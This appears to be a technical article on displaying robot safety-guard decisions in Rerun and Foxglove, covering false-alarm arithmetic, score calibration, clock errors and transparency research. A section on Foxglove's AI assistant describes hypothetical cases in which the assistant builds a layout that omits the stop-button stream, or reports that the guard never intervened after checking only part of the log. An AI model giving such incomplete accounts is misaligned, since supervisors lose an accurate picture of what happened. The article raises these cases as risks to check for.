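In the 3D view, one line can show where the robot drove, and a red line can show where the denied command would have taken it. Rerun's *Visible time range* includes code that draws a moving trail over a sliding time window, which would suit the path taken. The engineer's code logs the denied path as a second line when the guard denies an action. In Foxglove, the code publishes both lines as scene entities, or as the marker messages that the ROS 2 documentation describes. With the camera's calibration data, Foxglove's *Image panel* can also draw these lines over the camera picture, so a supervisor could see the red line end at the picker's feet.

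Part of that red line may be guesswork. A single command at 1.8 m/s covers 3.6 cm in its 20 ms cycle, which is too short to see on most screens. To draw a line 1.8 m long, the code must assume the policy would have repeated the same command for a second. But the robot planned the whole route through the taped-off aisle before the guard denied it, so the line can show that plan exactly. Drawing assumed paths as dashed lines and recorded plans as solid ones would let a supervisor distinguish them.

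WorldForge, a framework for running models that predict, plan and score robot actions, has a similar display that shows a reviewer the options a planner considered and how they scored. WorldForge's *Rerun Integration* describes a demonstration on PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table. The exported recording contains the candidate targets, the selected trajectory, a bar for each candidate's score, and bars for the computing time.

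For other plans, WorldForge exports a "success probability", which, like a risk score, needs to be checked against actual outcomes. WorldForge numbers plans, events and simulation steps separately, so plan 12 and event 12 may be minutes apart. To compare them with camera images, the reviewer needs a shared timeline, such as the log time that Rerun adds. WorldForge calls these recordings inspection artifacts and keeps its authoritative data elsewhere. It requires a version of Rerun older than 0.32, the release that introduced state lanes, so the export has to show statuses as text and numbers.

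### When a 20 ms denial fills three minutes

A band in a Rerun state lane lasts until the next state on the same entity, according to Rerun's *Visualize state changes and events*. Suppose an engineer logs only interventions to save storage, and the guard denies one command, then clamps another three minutes later. Rerun would draw the denial, which lasted 20 ms, as a red band three minutes long. A supervisor would think that the guard had blocked the robot for the whole three minutes.

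The sketch avoids this by also logging passes, so the next pass ends the red band. Repeated passes do not clutter the lane because Rerun starts a new band only when the state changes. To save storage, an engineer could log only the state changes, as long as they include each return to "pass".

A green band can be more dangerous because it can continue when nothing is checking the robot's commands any more. If the guard crashes just after a pass, Rerun extends the band to the end of the recording or of the visible time range. A separate program has to detect that verdicts have stopped, for example after 100 ms without one, and log an empty state, which ends the band and leaves a gap. In the simulated work cell in Rerun's *State timeline*, the lane for the robot's connection has gaps of this kind.

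Ending a band with an empty text is safer than ending it with a null value. In June 2026, the reference page for Rerun's *StateChange* stated that the lane ignores null values, while the current guide states that they end the band. In a version that ignores null values, the green band would continue after the guard had crashed.

Bands also don't show how many decisions they contain. The 20 clamps that slow the robot in front of the picker appear as one 400 ms amber band. If the guard denies two commands in a row under different rules, a supervisor sees a single red band and has to read the log to find the second rule. Foxglove can mark a point for every incoming message, which shows the number of decisions.

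A denial can also be too short to see. Foxglove's *State Transitions panel* shows the last 30 seconds of live data by default. If the panel is 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 30 ms, so a 20 ms denial is narrower than one pixel. With an eight-hour shift on the screen, each pixel covers almost 29 seconds. An engineer can add a lane called "denied in the last second", which turns red for one second after each denial. In the live window, that second is about 33 pixels wide, enough for an operator to notice. The investigator still needs the original lane to measure durations.

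Foxglove can make one row for each guard if a message contains a list of guards and their verdicts. If two guards in the list have the same name, the panel uses only the last one. For example, if a guard called "motion" denies a command and another "motion" later in the list passes it, the row shows a pass. If a guard is missing from a later message, the row has a gap. As in Rerun, engineers need a separate check to detect when the guard software sends no messages at all.

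Robots often send a state as a number, and Foxglove looks up its name in the message definition. If the definition lists 2 as both "DENIED" and "LIDAR_FAULT", Foxglove cannot determine which name applies, so its documentation recommends only one list of state names per definition.

Foxglove can also show the risk score as a coloured lane, using the first rule that the score matches. If the rule for "elevated" (0.5 or more) is listed above the rule for "critical" (0.8 or more), a score of 0.9 appears as elevated. The engineer therefore has to list the "critical" rule first.

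### Old pictures and missing scores

Suppose the camera fails at 14:30 while the aisle is empty. At 14:32:07 a picker steps out, the lidar detects them and the guard denies the command. An investigator who jumps to the denial in Foxglove may see the camera's last picture, of an empty aisle, beside a red bar, and could conclude that the guard stopped the robot for no reason.

This happens because Foxglove fetches the last message on every topic, even if it is several minutes old. Otherwise, a map that a robot published only once would disappear from the screen as soon as the user jumped to a later moment. Rerun's *re_viewer_context 0.30.2*, part of the viewer's source code, also shows the latest value unless the user sets a time range. A denied path therefore stays in the 3D view after the denial has ended, until the engineer's code logs an empty line.

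An engineer can show that a picture is old by plotting its age, the time at the cursor minus the capture time. At 30 frames a second, the age should stay below 33 ms plus the transmission delay. In the example, it would be more than two minutes. According to the ROS 2 documentation, Foxglove's Diagnostics panel can also list a component as stale if the robot publishes diagnostic messages.

Rerun can also hide newer values when a program logs data as static. Static data belongs to every timeline and takes precedence over time-stamped data of the same type on the same entity. Static logging suits the colours in the sketch, but if an engineer logged the risk threshold this way, later time-stamped changes to it would not appear.

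Missing scores are easy to misread too. If the risk program stops after a score of 0.2 and resumes five seconds later at 0.9, a plot that connects the points shows a steady rise, even though 250 scores are missing and nobody knows when the danger increased. Foxglove users can hide the connecting line. In Rerun, the time bar can also be misleading, because it automatically skips breaks in the data, so a long interruption may take up little space.

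Until version 3.5, Foxglove's Plot panel treated empty text as zero. If a risk program sent an empty text field when it failed, the panel could have shown a risk score of zero, the lowest risk on the scale. According to the release notes, Foxglove now treats such fields as missing. Invalid values in lidar data are easier to recognise because, since version 2.49, Foxglove has drawn them as a moving checkerboard when the colour of the points represents a measurement.

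Since version 3.5, Foxglove users have been able to scroll through the text log without changing the moment shown in the camera and plot panels. This helps an investigator look for a related message, but they may then match a reason in the log with a camera image from a different moment. Clicking "Follow playback" returns the log to the moment shown in the other panels.

### Spikes in crowded plots

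Eight minutes of risk scores at 50 a second make 24,000 points. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, 24 points share each pixel, so the software needs a rule for what to draw. Rerun's *aggregation_policy.hpp* lists the available methods. The table shows their results for one pixel with 23 scores of 0.10 and one of 0.95, where the threshold is 0.7.

| Method | What appears on the plot | Is the violation visible? |
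|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.14 | No |
| Max | 0.95 | Yes |
| Min | 0.10 | No |
| MinMax | A vertical line from 0.10 to 0.95 | Yes |
| MinMaxAverage | 0.53 | No |

For a risk score, MinMax is the best choice because it preserves both the spike and the normal level. Rerun can also draw every point, but the plot is then slower to draw and harder to read. The average works for slow signals such as battery charge, but here it would leave the state lane red while the score above it stayed far below the limit, which a supervisor might mistake for a fault in the guard.

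According to its source code, Rerun also combines values that have the same time stamp at every zoom level, so zooming in does not always separate them. If two guards log scores of 0.2 and 0.9 at the same moment on the same entity, averaging gives 0.55. Each guard should therefore have its own entity. The same problem can arise on the "frame" timeline in the sketch, because the policy makes five proposals for every three camera frames, so some decisions share a frame number. That timeline is useful for finding the picture that the guard used, while "robot_time" is better for reading scores and durations.

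Foxglove also draws fewer points in large plots. Foxglove's *Announcing seamless efficient loading of time range data* claims that this preserves "the visual fidelity and outliers" of a signal. An engineer can test this by adding a single score of 0.95 to a long recording and checking whether it is still visible when the plot shows the whole recording.

### What a clock error of 100 ms does

A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm in 100 ms. If the camera's clock is off by 100 ms, every picture shows the robot 20 cm from where it was when the other sensors took their measurements.

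This is enough to make a correct decision look wrong. Suppose the robot is 1.9 m from a picker when the guard applies the 2 m rule and clamps the speed. A picture from 100 ms earlier shows a distance of 2.1 m, so the guard seems to have intervened too soon. If the clock is wrong in the other direction, the picture shows 1.7 m and the guard seems to have intervened too late. If the picker is walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the error in distance grows from 20 to 35 cm.

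A constant clock error is fairly easy to correct. An investigator can find an event that two sensors recorded, such as the moment when the wheels stopped and the camera picture stopped moving, and shift one clock by the difference. With a camera that records 30 frames a second, this method is accurate only to about 33 ms, or 7 cm at full speed. Foxglove's documentation advises users to apply such offsets so that all sources count from the same starting point.

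A clock that runs too fast or too slow needs repeated correction. If it gains 50 microseconds every second, it will be 0.18 s ahead after an hour and 1.44 s ahead after an eight-hour shift. A robot at full speed travels almost 2.9 m in 1.44 s. An offset measured in the morning would then be useless for investigating an accident that afternoon.

Even with perfect clocks, a program receives a measurement after the sensor takes it. The times in this example are illustrative.

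| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The camera captures a frame |
| 30 ms | The guard receives it |
| 50 ms | The guard denies the command |
| 52 ms | The recorder stores the decision |
| 90 ms | The recorder stores the frame, after compressing it |

In order of log time, the decision comes 38 ms before the frame that caused it. If the investigator puts the cursor on the decision, the newest frame stored by that point is two frames older than the one the guard used. At 2 m/s, the robot is 13 cm farther back in the older frame. If the picker had just stepped out from behind the rack, that frame might not show them.

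Capture time therefore shows what was in front of the robot at each moment, while the guard's receive time shows what information the guard had. The safest way to pair a decision with the right picture is for the guard to record the number of the frame it used, as the sketch does. In Foxglove, the user chooses which timestamp to use for each series in a plot or state lane. If the risk score uses publish time and the decisions use log time, the two will be slightly misaligned even when their axes are linked, so both should use the same setting.

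### Live view and replay

A live view is always somewhat out of date. If the denial in the table reaches the operator's screen at 450 ms, it arrives 400 ms after the guard made it. A robot that continued at 2 m/s would have travelled 80 cm in that time.

A replay removes this delay. In a live connection, Foxglove sets a message's log time to when the viewer receives it, but in a recording the log time is usually when the robot stored the message. An investigator who opens the robot's recording therefore sees the denial about 400 ms earlier than the operator did, which could be unfair if the operator's reaction time is in question. To reconstruct what was on the operator's screen, the company also has to record when each message arrived there. Rerun can store this as a receive time alongside the capture time in the same stream.

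In Foxglove's State Transitions panel, an investigator can click a red band to jump to that moment, but only in recorded data. An operator watching live who notices a denial 20 seconds late can't use the band to go back to it. Rerun's developers removed the option to follow a recording file while another program is still writing it. They recommend sending the data to the viewer and to a file at the same time, which gives the operator a live view and the investigator a recording.

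Rerun also has a setting called "Switch to newly streamed recordings", which makes the viewer replace the current recording when a new one arrives. An operator watching robot 7 could suddenly see robot 12 instead. With the setting off, Rerun 0.43 adds the new recording to a list and leaves the current one open.

### What engineers still have to build

Both viewers already include everything in the layout table, but engineers have to write the code that turns the guard's records into states, draws the denied path, detects a silent guard and computes the age of a picture. Rerun reduces this work a little, because its state lane can use any existing stream of text, numbers or true-or-false values. For example, if a robot's software already logs its mode as text, an engineer can map that text to a lane. In Foxglove, engineers can add panels, message converters and small scripts.

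Custom code can introduce faults. Before version 3.6, an error in one add-on that converts messages could crash the whole Foxglove viewer at startup. Foxglove now reports the error and names the add-on, and it warns users before they install an unvetted one. An operator who depends on a customised screen still needs to know what to do if that screen disappears.

Rerun's state lane is the least settled part of the layout. The release notes for Rerun 0.32.0 introduced it as an experimental feature. In July 2026, the *StateTimelineView* reference page still called it unstable and warned that new versions might not be able to read old data. The current guide no longer has such a warning. In May 2026, *Visualize state changes* described the lane's final band as continuing indefinitely, but the band now stops at the end of the recording or visible range. Since Rerun 0.37, long recordings have opened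 with a window around the cursor instead of the whole timeline.

It would be sensible to keep the original MCAP file or decision log as the safety record and use Rerun's version only for display. An investigator may need to open the recording years later, and the record should not depend on how one version of a viewer draws a band.

Foxglove also promotes its software to operators. On its *Defense* page, the company says that Scout AI, a maker of military robots, uses a custom add-on to monitor its fleet and start missions, sometimes on a tablet. On the same page, it says that Saronic, which builds uncrewed boats, goes from finding a problem to fixing it in under 24 hours, and that Breaker Industries has cut the work on internal tools by more than 70%. These are marketing figures without a published method. Even if accurate, they concern engineering time and would not show that operators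 supervise robots more safely.

### AI assistants that build the display

Foxglove includes an AI assistant that can answer questions about a recording, arrange panels and write scripts. According to Foxglove's *Agent sidebar*, its answers are "grounded in real data, not guesses". Users can check part of the vendor's claim by opening a list of every search the assistant made, with the settings it used and the data it received. An answer can also include a link that moves the cursor to the relevant moment in the recording.

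The assistant can read data without asking, but it needs permission to change a layout. The user can allow one change, all changes of that type in the conversation, or all of them on that device. If a layout already exists, the user can first review which panels the assistant would add, remove or alter. Users who have chosen "Always allow" no longer get this prompt.

The review lists changes to panels, so it can't reveal a stream that was missing both before and after the change. Suppose a worker presses the stop button and a supervisor asks the assistant for a layout that explains why the robot stopped. The assistant adds the camera, risk score and guard's decisions but leaves out the stop button. Every panel is correct, the lane is green, and the supervisor may suspect the navigation software. Comparing the layout with the full list of topics in the recording would reveal the omission.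 A company could also require a fixed set of panels for safety reviews and let the assistant add to that set but not remove from it.

An answer in words can omit data in the same way. If the assistant reads only the decision log and finds no denials, it may report that the guard did not intervene, even if the guard clamped the speed twenty times. A reader could tell from the list of searches that the assistant never looked for clamps, but only if they opened the list and knew that clamps exist.

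In version 3.6, Foxglove extended the assistant to unattended work. Its "Automations" can examine and sort new recordings as they arrive, so engineers do not have to review them all by hand. Foxglove labels the results as AI-generated and shows which model produced them. However, if an automation classes a near miss as routine, an engineer may never open the recording. A manager could estimate how often this happens by having someone review a random sample of the recordings classed as routine.

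Similar caution applies to the search function. Foxglove says a new model is better at finding small objects and objects near the edge of the picture, which implies the old one missed more of them. If a search for people near the robot returns nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that nobody was there. A search also returns at most 400 results, so it may not list every match from a busy shift.

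Rerun's connection is more limited. In version 0.43, an experimental tool lets an outside AI assistant read what the user has selected in the viewer, such as a stream or recording. An investigator could select the red band and ask about it without typing its name. The selection only identifies the data, so the assistant would still have to read the surrounding camera, lidar and stop-button streams to explain the stop.

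## What calculation shows about thresholds, false alarms and risk scores

A red band on a timeline shows that the guard denied a command. The probability that there was a real hazard depends on how often hazards occur, what share of them the guard catches and how often it denies a command when there is no hazard. The supervisor's screen shows none of these numbers, but an engineer can estimate them and calculate the probability.

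### What a threshold trades

A guard that relies on a risk score needs a threshold, such as 0.7, above which it reacts. If there is a hazard, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is none, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is correct. The detection rate is the share of hazards that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

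*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on simulated robot arms. Its program, VLA-TuG, reads a policy's internal signals and scores how likely the robot is to fail at its task, for example by missing its grip. One way to set the threshold is to record the highest score in each of a set of successful runs and choose a value that 90% of these peaks stay below. About 10% of later successful runs should then cause a false alarm. The table shows averages over 14 tests, and "caught" means the alarm came no later than the failure.

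| Intended false-alarm rate | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures caught, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| 30% | 29% | 83% | 57% | 77% |
| 50% | 46% | 92% | 79% | 90% |

On familiar tasks, catching 92% of failures instead of 53% produces five times as many false alarms. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate is well above the intended rate because the method relies on the assumption that new runs resemble the recorded ones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses the same assumption for its thresholds.

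Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter method, which sets targets for both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate and returns no threshold if the recordings can't support them. In half of the tests, it could not guarantee even a 10% detection rate with a false-alarm target of 10%. With looser targets, it returned a threshold in 7 to 10 of the 14 tests. When it did, both targets always held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm target held in only 40 to 86% of those tests.

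Researchers often summarise a detector with AUROC, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. Detectors with similar AUROCs can still differ in how many false alarms they produce, which matters to operators. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, compared two detectors with AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.988, and the first produced half as many false alarms.

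### From detection rate to predictive value

The predictive value is the share of alarms that correspond to a real hazard. If *h* is the share of cases with a hazard, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

predictive value = *h* × *d* / (*h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction counts the hits, and the bottom counts all alarms. Take 1,000 runs, of which 100 fail, and the strictest threshold in the table on familiar tasks. It catches 53 of the failures and raises about 84 false alarms in the other 900 runs, so 39% of the alarms are real. The same threshold gives very different results when failures are more or less common:

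| Share of runs that fail | Predictive value |
|---|---|
| 58% | 89% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 1% |

About 58% of runs in the simulated tasks failed, and Podolinsky and colleagues measured a predictive value of 90% at this threshold, meaning that 90% of alarms were real. A supplier could truthfully quote that figure to a company whose robots fail once in 500 runs, but only about one in a hundred of that company's alarms would be real.

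### 144 false denials in one shift

If a guard checks 1.44 million commands in an eight-hour shift and wrongly denies 0.01% of them, it makes 144 false denials, or one every 200 seconds on average. If the shift also includes two real hazards and the guard catches each with a probability of 0.99, it catches an average of 1.98. Only about 1.4% of its denials (1.98 of 145.98) are then responses to real hazards.

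Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Assumption changed | Predictive value |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| The guard catches every hazard | 1.4% |
| 20 hazards per shift instead of 2 | 12% |
| False-denial rate of 0.001% instead of 0.01% | 12% |
| False denials come in runs of 20 | 22% |
| False denials come in runs of 72 | 50% |

The last two rows don't change the guard's error rate. The first calculation counts a hazard as one episode however long it lasts, but counts every false denial separately. A guard that mistakes a shadow for a person will probably do so for longer than 20 ms. If the mistake lasts 0.4 s, it produces 20 denials in a row, so the 144 false denials make up about seven episodes, or two if it lasts 1.44 s.

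Counting single checks for both real and false alarms gives another answer. If each hazard lasts two seconds, the two hazards cover 200 checks. The guard denies 198 of them, and 58% of all denials occur during a real hazard. A predictive value therefore means little unless the engineer states what counts as one alarm. Counting episodes suits an operator best, with denials grouped by a stated rule such as "denials less than a second apart belong together".

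Published error rates also use different units. *FailureSpot* (2026) judges every time step separately. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts whole runs, so a successful run counts as one false alarm whether it had one warning or fifty.

In the example, if each task takes 30 seconds, or 1,500 checks, and false denials occur independently in 0.01% of checks, about 14% of tasks will contain at least one false denial. VLA-TuG's strictest threshold gave false alarms in 9% of successful runs on familiar tasks and 16% on new ones, so 0.01% is not an unusually pessimistic assumption.

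These measured rates already group false alarms by run, and the predictive value is still low. If two tasks fail in a shift of 960 tasks, each 30 seconds long, VLA-TuG's rates on familiar tasks imply about 89 false alarms and one true alarm, a predictive value of 1.2%. Grouping therefore helps only if it leaves few false episodes, and nothing in these results suggests that it will. However, the results come from robot arms failing at tasks, and a guard that measures the distance to a person may do much better.

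*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports better results from a real robot that packs reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures and never triggered a recovery by mistake in 40 trials. But 40 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 7%, or about 70 false alarms in 960 tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 960 would take about 2,900 tasks in a row without a false alarm, or three full shifts.

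Even a predictive value of 50% can mean a lot of work. With 40 robots, two real and two false alarms per robot per shift add up to about 160 alarms, one every three minutes.

The predictive value an alarm needs depends on what the alarm triggers. In *MOON* (2026), an alarm erases a navigation policy's memory of earlier camera images. In simulation, erasing it just after the robot had left its route raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6%, but erasing it while the robot was on course lowered the rate from 76.0% to 48.3%. The gain is 14.9 percentage points and the loss 27.7, so on these figures erasing the memory raises the success rate overall only if at least 65% of alarms are real. *RESCUE* (2026) argues for evaluating monitors this way, together with the interventions they trigger.

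### Why a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance

A score is calibrated if it matches what happens. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the standard definition for robots: among the trials in which a robot reports 80% confidence, it should succeed in 80%. For a risk score, an engineer can collect all the moments with a score near 0.8 and count how often a hazard followed within, say, five seconds. These numbers are invented:

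| Risk score | Moments | Hazard followed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 25 | 25% |

Hazards become more frequent as this score rises, so it ranks the moments correctly and would work well with a threshold. But it is wrong as a probability, because a score of 0.8 corresponds to a 25% chance of a hazard. The average gap between score and frequency, weighted by the number of moments, is 29 percentage points (the expected calibration error), and the largest gap is 55 points (the maximum calibration error).

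An engineer could correct the display by showing "25%" instead of 0.8. But with only 100 moments, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 34%. The correction may also be wrong in a busier warehouse where hazards are more common. The table would also understate the danger if the guard was intervening during the count, a problem Chen and Nan warn about in training data.

Some scores cannot be probabilities, and Podolinsky and colleagues say that a failure score need not be one. One version of the detector in *SAFE* (2025) adds a value between 0 and 1 at every time step, so after 75 steps the score can be between 0 and 75. The score cannot fall during a run, even if the robot recovers. *SAFE* compares it with a threshold that changes over time, which works for raising an alarm, but a supervisor who saw the score on a screen would need an explanation of it.

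### Scores that lag and scores that fall too soon

Software often averages a score over a sliding window so that one noisy reading doesn't set off an alarm. *MOON*, for example, averages over the latest decisions. But the average lags behind the danger. Suppose a display shows the average score over the last second, and the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when a picker steps out. The average takes 0.75 s to reach a threshold of 0.7, and a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time.

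When the picker leaves, the average takes one second to return to 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would start the alarm earlier, at 0.25 s, but it would then continue for 0.75 s after the danger had passed.

A window that counts interventions, like the ten-second one behind DAM's gauge, has the same problem over a longer period. If a robot resumes at 2 m/s after a denial, it can be almost 20 m away in an empty aisle before the denial drops out of the count.

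The opposite error is more dangerous. The guard might deny two commands because a picker is kneeling in front of the robot, and the robot halts. The policy then proposes no commands, so the guard denies none. Eleven seconds later the picker is still there, but the count of recent denials is zero, and a gauge based only on that count shows the lowest level. An operator who trusts the gauge might restart the robot.

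Engineers can prevent this by freezing the level while the robot is halted, or by showing "no commands to check" instead of a low score. They can also calculate the risk from the lidar distance, which the robot still measures when stopped.

### What delay rules cost at 2 m/s

A delay rule raises an alarm only if the score stays above the threshold for several checks in a row. Ahmed and colleagues use three frames. If the 144 false denials were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 700,000 shifts. If they came in runs of 20, all seven runs would raise an alarm. Delay rules remove isolated errors, but a guard that misclassifies a shadow as a person for 0.4 s will still raise a false alarm.

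Requiring three detections in a row instead of one adds two checks, which take 40 ms at 50 checks a second. VLA-TuG produced a score only every 400 ms in its simulated tests, so the same rule would add 0.8 s. The delay grows if the guard detects the hazard only intermittently. If each check has a 70% chance of detecting a person, the first detection takes 1.4 checks on average, but three in a row take 6.4.

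Separate on and off thresholds prevent an alarm from repeatedly starting and stopping, as it would with a single threshold of 0.7 and a score that wavers between 0.65 and 0.75. If the alarm starts at 0.7 and ends only below 0.5, the operator gets one continuous alarm. It starts as early as before but ends later, by two seconds if the score falls by 0.1 per second. Creating the gap by raising the on threshold instead would reduce the warning time.

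| Rule | Delay | Distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks in a row, 50 per second | 0.04 s | 8 cm |
| Three scores in a row, one every 400 ms | 0.8 s | 1.6 m |
| One-second average, in the picker example | 0.75 s | 1.5 m |
| On threshold raised from 0.7 to 0.8, score rising by 0.2 per second | 0.5 s | 1 m |
| Off threshold lowered from 0.7 to 0.5 | None at the start | 0 |

Even a 40 ms delay can be too long for an emergency stop. At 1.8 m/s, a robot travels about 7 cm in that time, so one that would have stopped 5 cm short of a picker would hit them. The guard should therefore act on the first reading, and only the operator's alarm should wait for more readings.

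### A test of vision-language models

Engineers could also give the monitoring task to a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that interprets images and text. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, on 25 recordings of real robots. The models, which had not been trained for the task, had to label each moment safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

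| Case study | Setting | Frames | Unsafe frames | Distance that counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRoN | Indoors among people | 16,862 | 211 | Below 0.6 m, or contact |
| PAL Robotics | Indoors among obstacles | 9,249 | 962 | Below 0.35 m |
| CrowdBot | Outdoors in crowds | 8,801 | 246 | Below 0.5 m |

Farooq and colleagues tested each model with 16 history lengths, from 2 to 32 camera images in steps of two. They ran every length with images alone and again with motion and lidar data added. No length was best for all models. With the added data, Qwen labelled more frames correctly when given 30 or 32 images, while InternVL with images alone often did better with two.

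Qwen was the most accurate model, with 72 to 73% of its labels correct from images alone. Labelling every frame "safe" would have been almost as accurate, because 71.6% of the frames were safe. None of the 96 combinations of model, input and history length correctly labelled more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419.

The models were better at detecting developing danger. With 32 images and the added data, Qwen found half of the potentially unsafe frames, and the published scores imply that about half of its "potentially unsafe" labels were correct. Up to two-thirds of these warnings could have been justified, because some of the wrong labels may have been on frames that were actually unsafe.

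A model's stated confidence did not always indicate whether it was right. Qwen was more confident when it was right, but InternVL, given 26 to 32 images and no other data, was clearly more confident when it was wrong. Showing InternVL's confidence beside its label would therefore mislead a supervisor.

Farooq and colleagues also checked whether a "potentially unsafe" label came early enough before each of 86 unsafe events. The time needed is the sum of the reaction time, the braking time and a margin. The warehouse robot takes one second to brake from 2 m/s. With one second to react and a half-second margin, the warning has to come at least 2.5 s before the event. In the most generous version of the test, a warning counted as actionable if it came up to five seconds before that limit.

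| Model and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 32 images with motion and lidar data | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

With six images, InternVL gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, which Farooq and colleagues count as high coverage. But it labelled only 54% of all frames correctly, and a model that called every frame "potentially unsafe" would reach almost full coverage without recognising anything. The event results leave out warnings that weren't followed by an unsafe event, so an engineer can't use them to calculate what share of InternVL's warnings were correct.

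## What experiments show about understanding automated decisions

An operator who sees a red band on the screen has to work out why the guard stopped the robot and what the robot will do next. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley's widely used definition divides it into three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen.

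In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory used the same three levels to propose what an automated system should display. Their model, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, starts with the system's goals and current actions, then adds its reasons, then the expected outcome and how uncertain that is. The table applies the model to the warehouse robot, using invented values for the aisle number, the delay and the accuracy of the distance.

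| Level | A picker steps out | The aisle is taped off |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Noticing | Commanded speed 1.0 m/s, actual speed 1.8 m/s and falling | Robot stopped, route denied |
| 2. Understanding | Person 1.6 m away, outlined in the camera picture; the limit within 2 m is 1.0 m/s | Aisle 4 closed after a spill, shaded on the map |
| 3. Projecting | Robot will slow to 0.5 m/s within 1 m of the person; distance accurate to 8 cm | Robot will wait until someone approves another route; order about 6 minutes late |

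The robot slows down for the picker in 0.4 s, before anyone could read these lines. It waits at the taped-off aisle, so the operator has time to use all three levels.

Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, while Chen's describe what is on the screen. A display can include all three of Chen's levels while the operator reaches none of Endsley's, for example because they are watching another robot. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether showing more information improves understanding.

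### Seventeen experiments on transparency

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experimental studies from safety-critical fields, selected from 1,714 search results. About half were military. The studies compared displays that gave more or less information about how an automated system works. The benefits of showing more information depended on what participants had to do.

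| Task | Studies | Performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the system's proposals | 6 | Usually better at telling right proposals from wrong ones; mixed effects on speed | No change found |
| Supervise the system and take over when needed | 5 | Moderate improvement overall | Lower in several, higher in one |
| Only monitor the system | 6 | Rarely measured | No clear pattern |

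A warehouse operator spends most of a shift monitoring robots, the task for which the review has the weakest evidence that showing reasons helps. The evidence is better for judging proposals, which is closer to what the operator does when a robot stops and waits for an answer. The review therefore supports showing reasons after a stop more strongly than showing them all day.

Twelve of the studies used people without experience of the job, usually students or local residents, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. Some researchers measured awareness by freezing the simulation and asking questions about the situation, while others asked participants to rate their own awareness. One study used both methods and found a benefit only with the questions. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that self-ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness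 itself. A company testing a warehouse display should therefore blank the screen and ask operators where the nearest person is and which rule stopped the robot, instead of asking whether the display was clear.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the best-known experiments on proposals. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and a program recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of every eight missions, the program's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. A guard could make the same kind of mistake if it kept denying a route through aisle 4 because staff had cleaned up the spill but nobody had updated the map.

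Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. A participant who always accepted the first plan would be right in five of the eight missions (62.5%), so only a higher score shows that the participant was checking the program's advice.

Results were less encouraging in Guznov and colleagues' experiment, which van de Merwe and colleagues include in their review and which is close to the warehouse case. Participants supervised a simple robot on a track and put it back whenever it left its route. In one version, the robot's messages gave the obstacle it had detected and the direction it was turning. A fuller version added the purpose, "in order to avoid a collision". This improved neither awareness nor performance, and participants reported a higher workload, probably because they had more to read. Most people can guess why a robot turns away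 from an obstacle, so the third level may help only when the outcome is not obvious.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed the experiments based on Chen's model and judged that they had not yet validated it. Researchers had assigned the same kind of information to different levels, so two displays labelled "level 2" could differ in content. The reviewers also wanted a control condition without transparency information. They describe the effects on awareness in one experiment as small but give effect sizes of 0.6 to 0.7 for eta squared, the share of variation in results that a condition explains. Those values would be very large, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

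Later evidence has not settled whether transparency helps. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. It may still help in some tasks, because averaging over very different tasks can hide real benefits. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators, who had to interpret information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance in collision avoidance but did not affect workload. Because the participants worked in the relevant profession, this evidence is more relevant to trained operators than most experiments with students.

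### Where the reason appears on the screen

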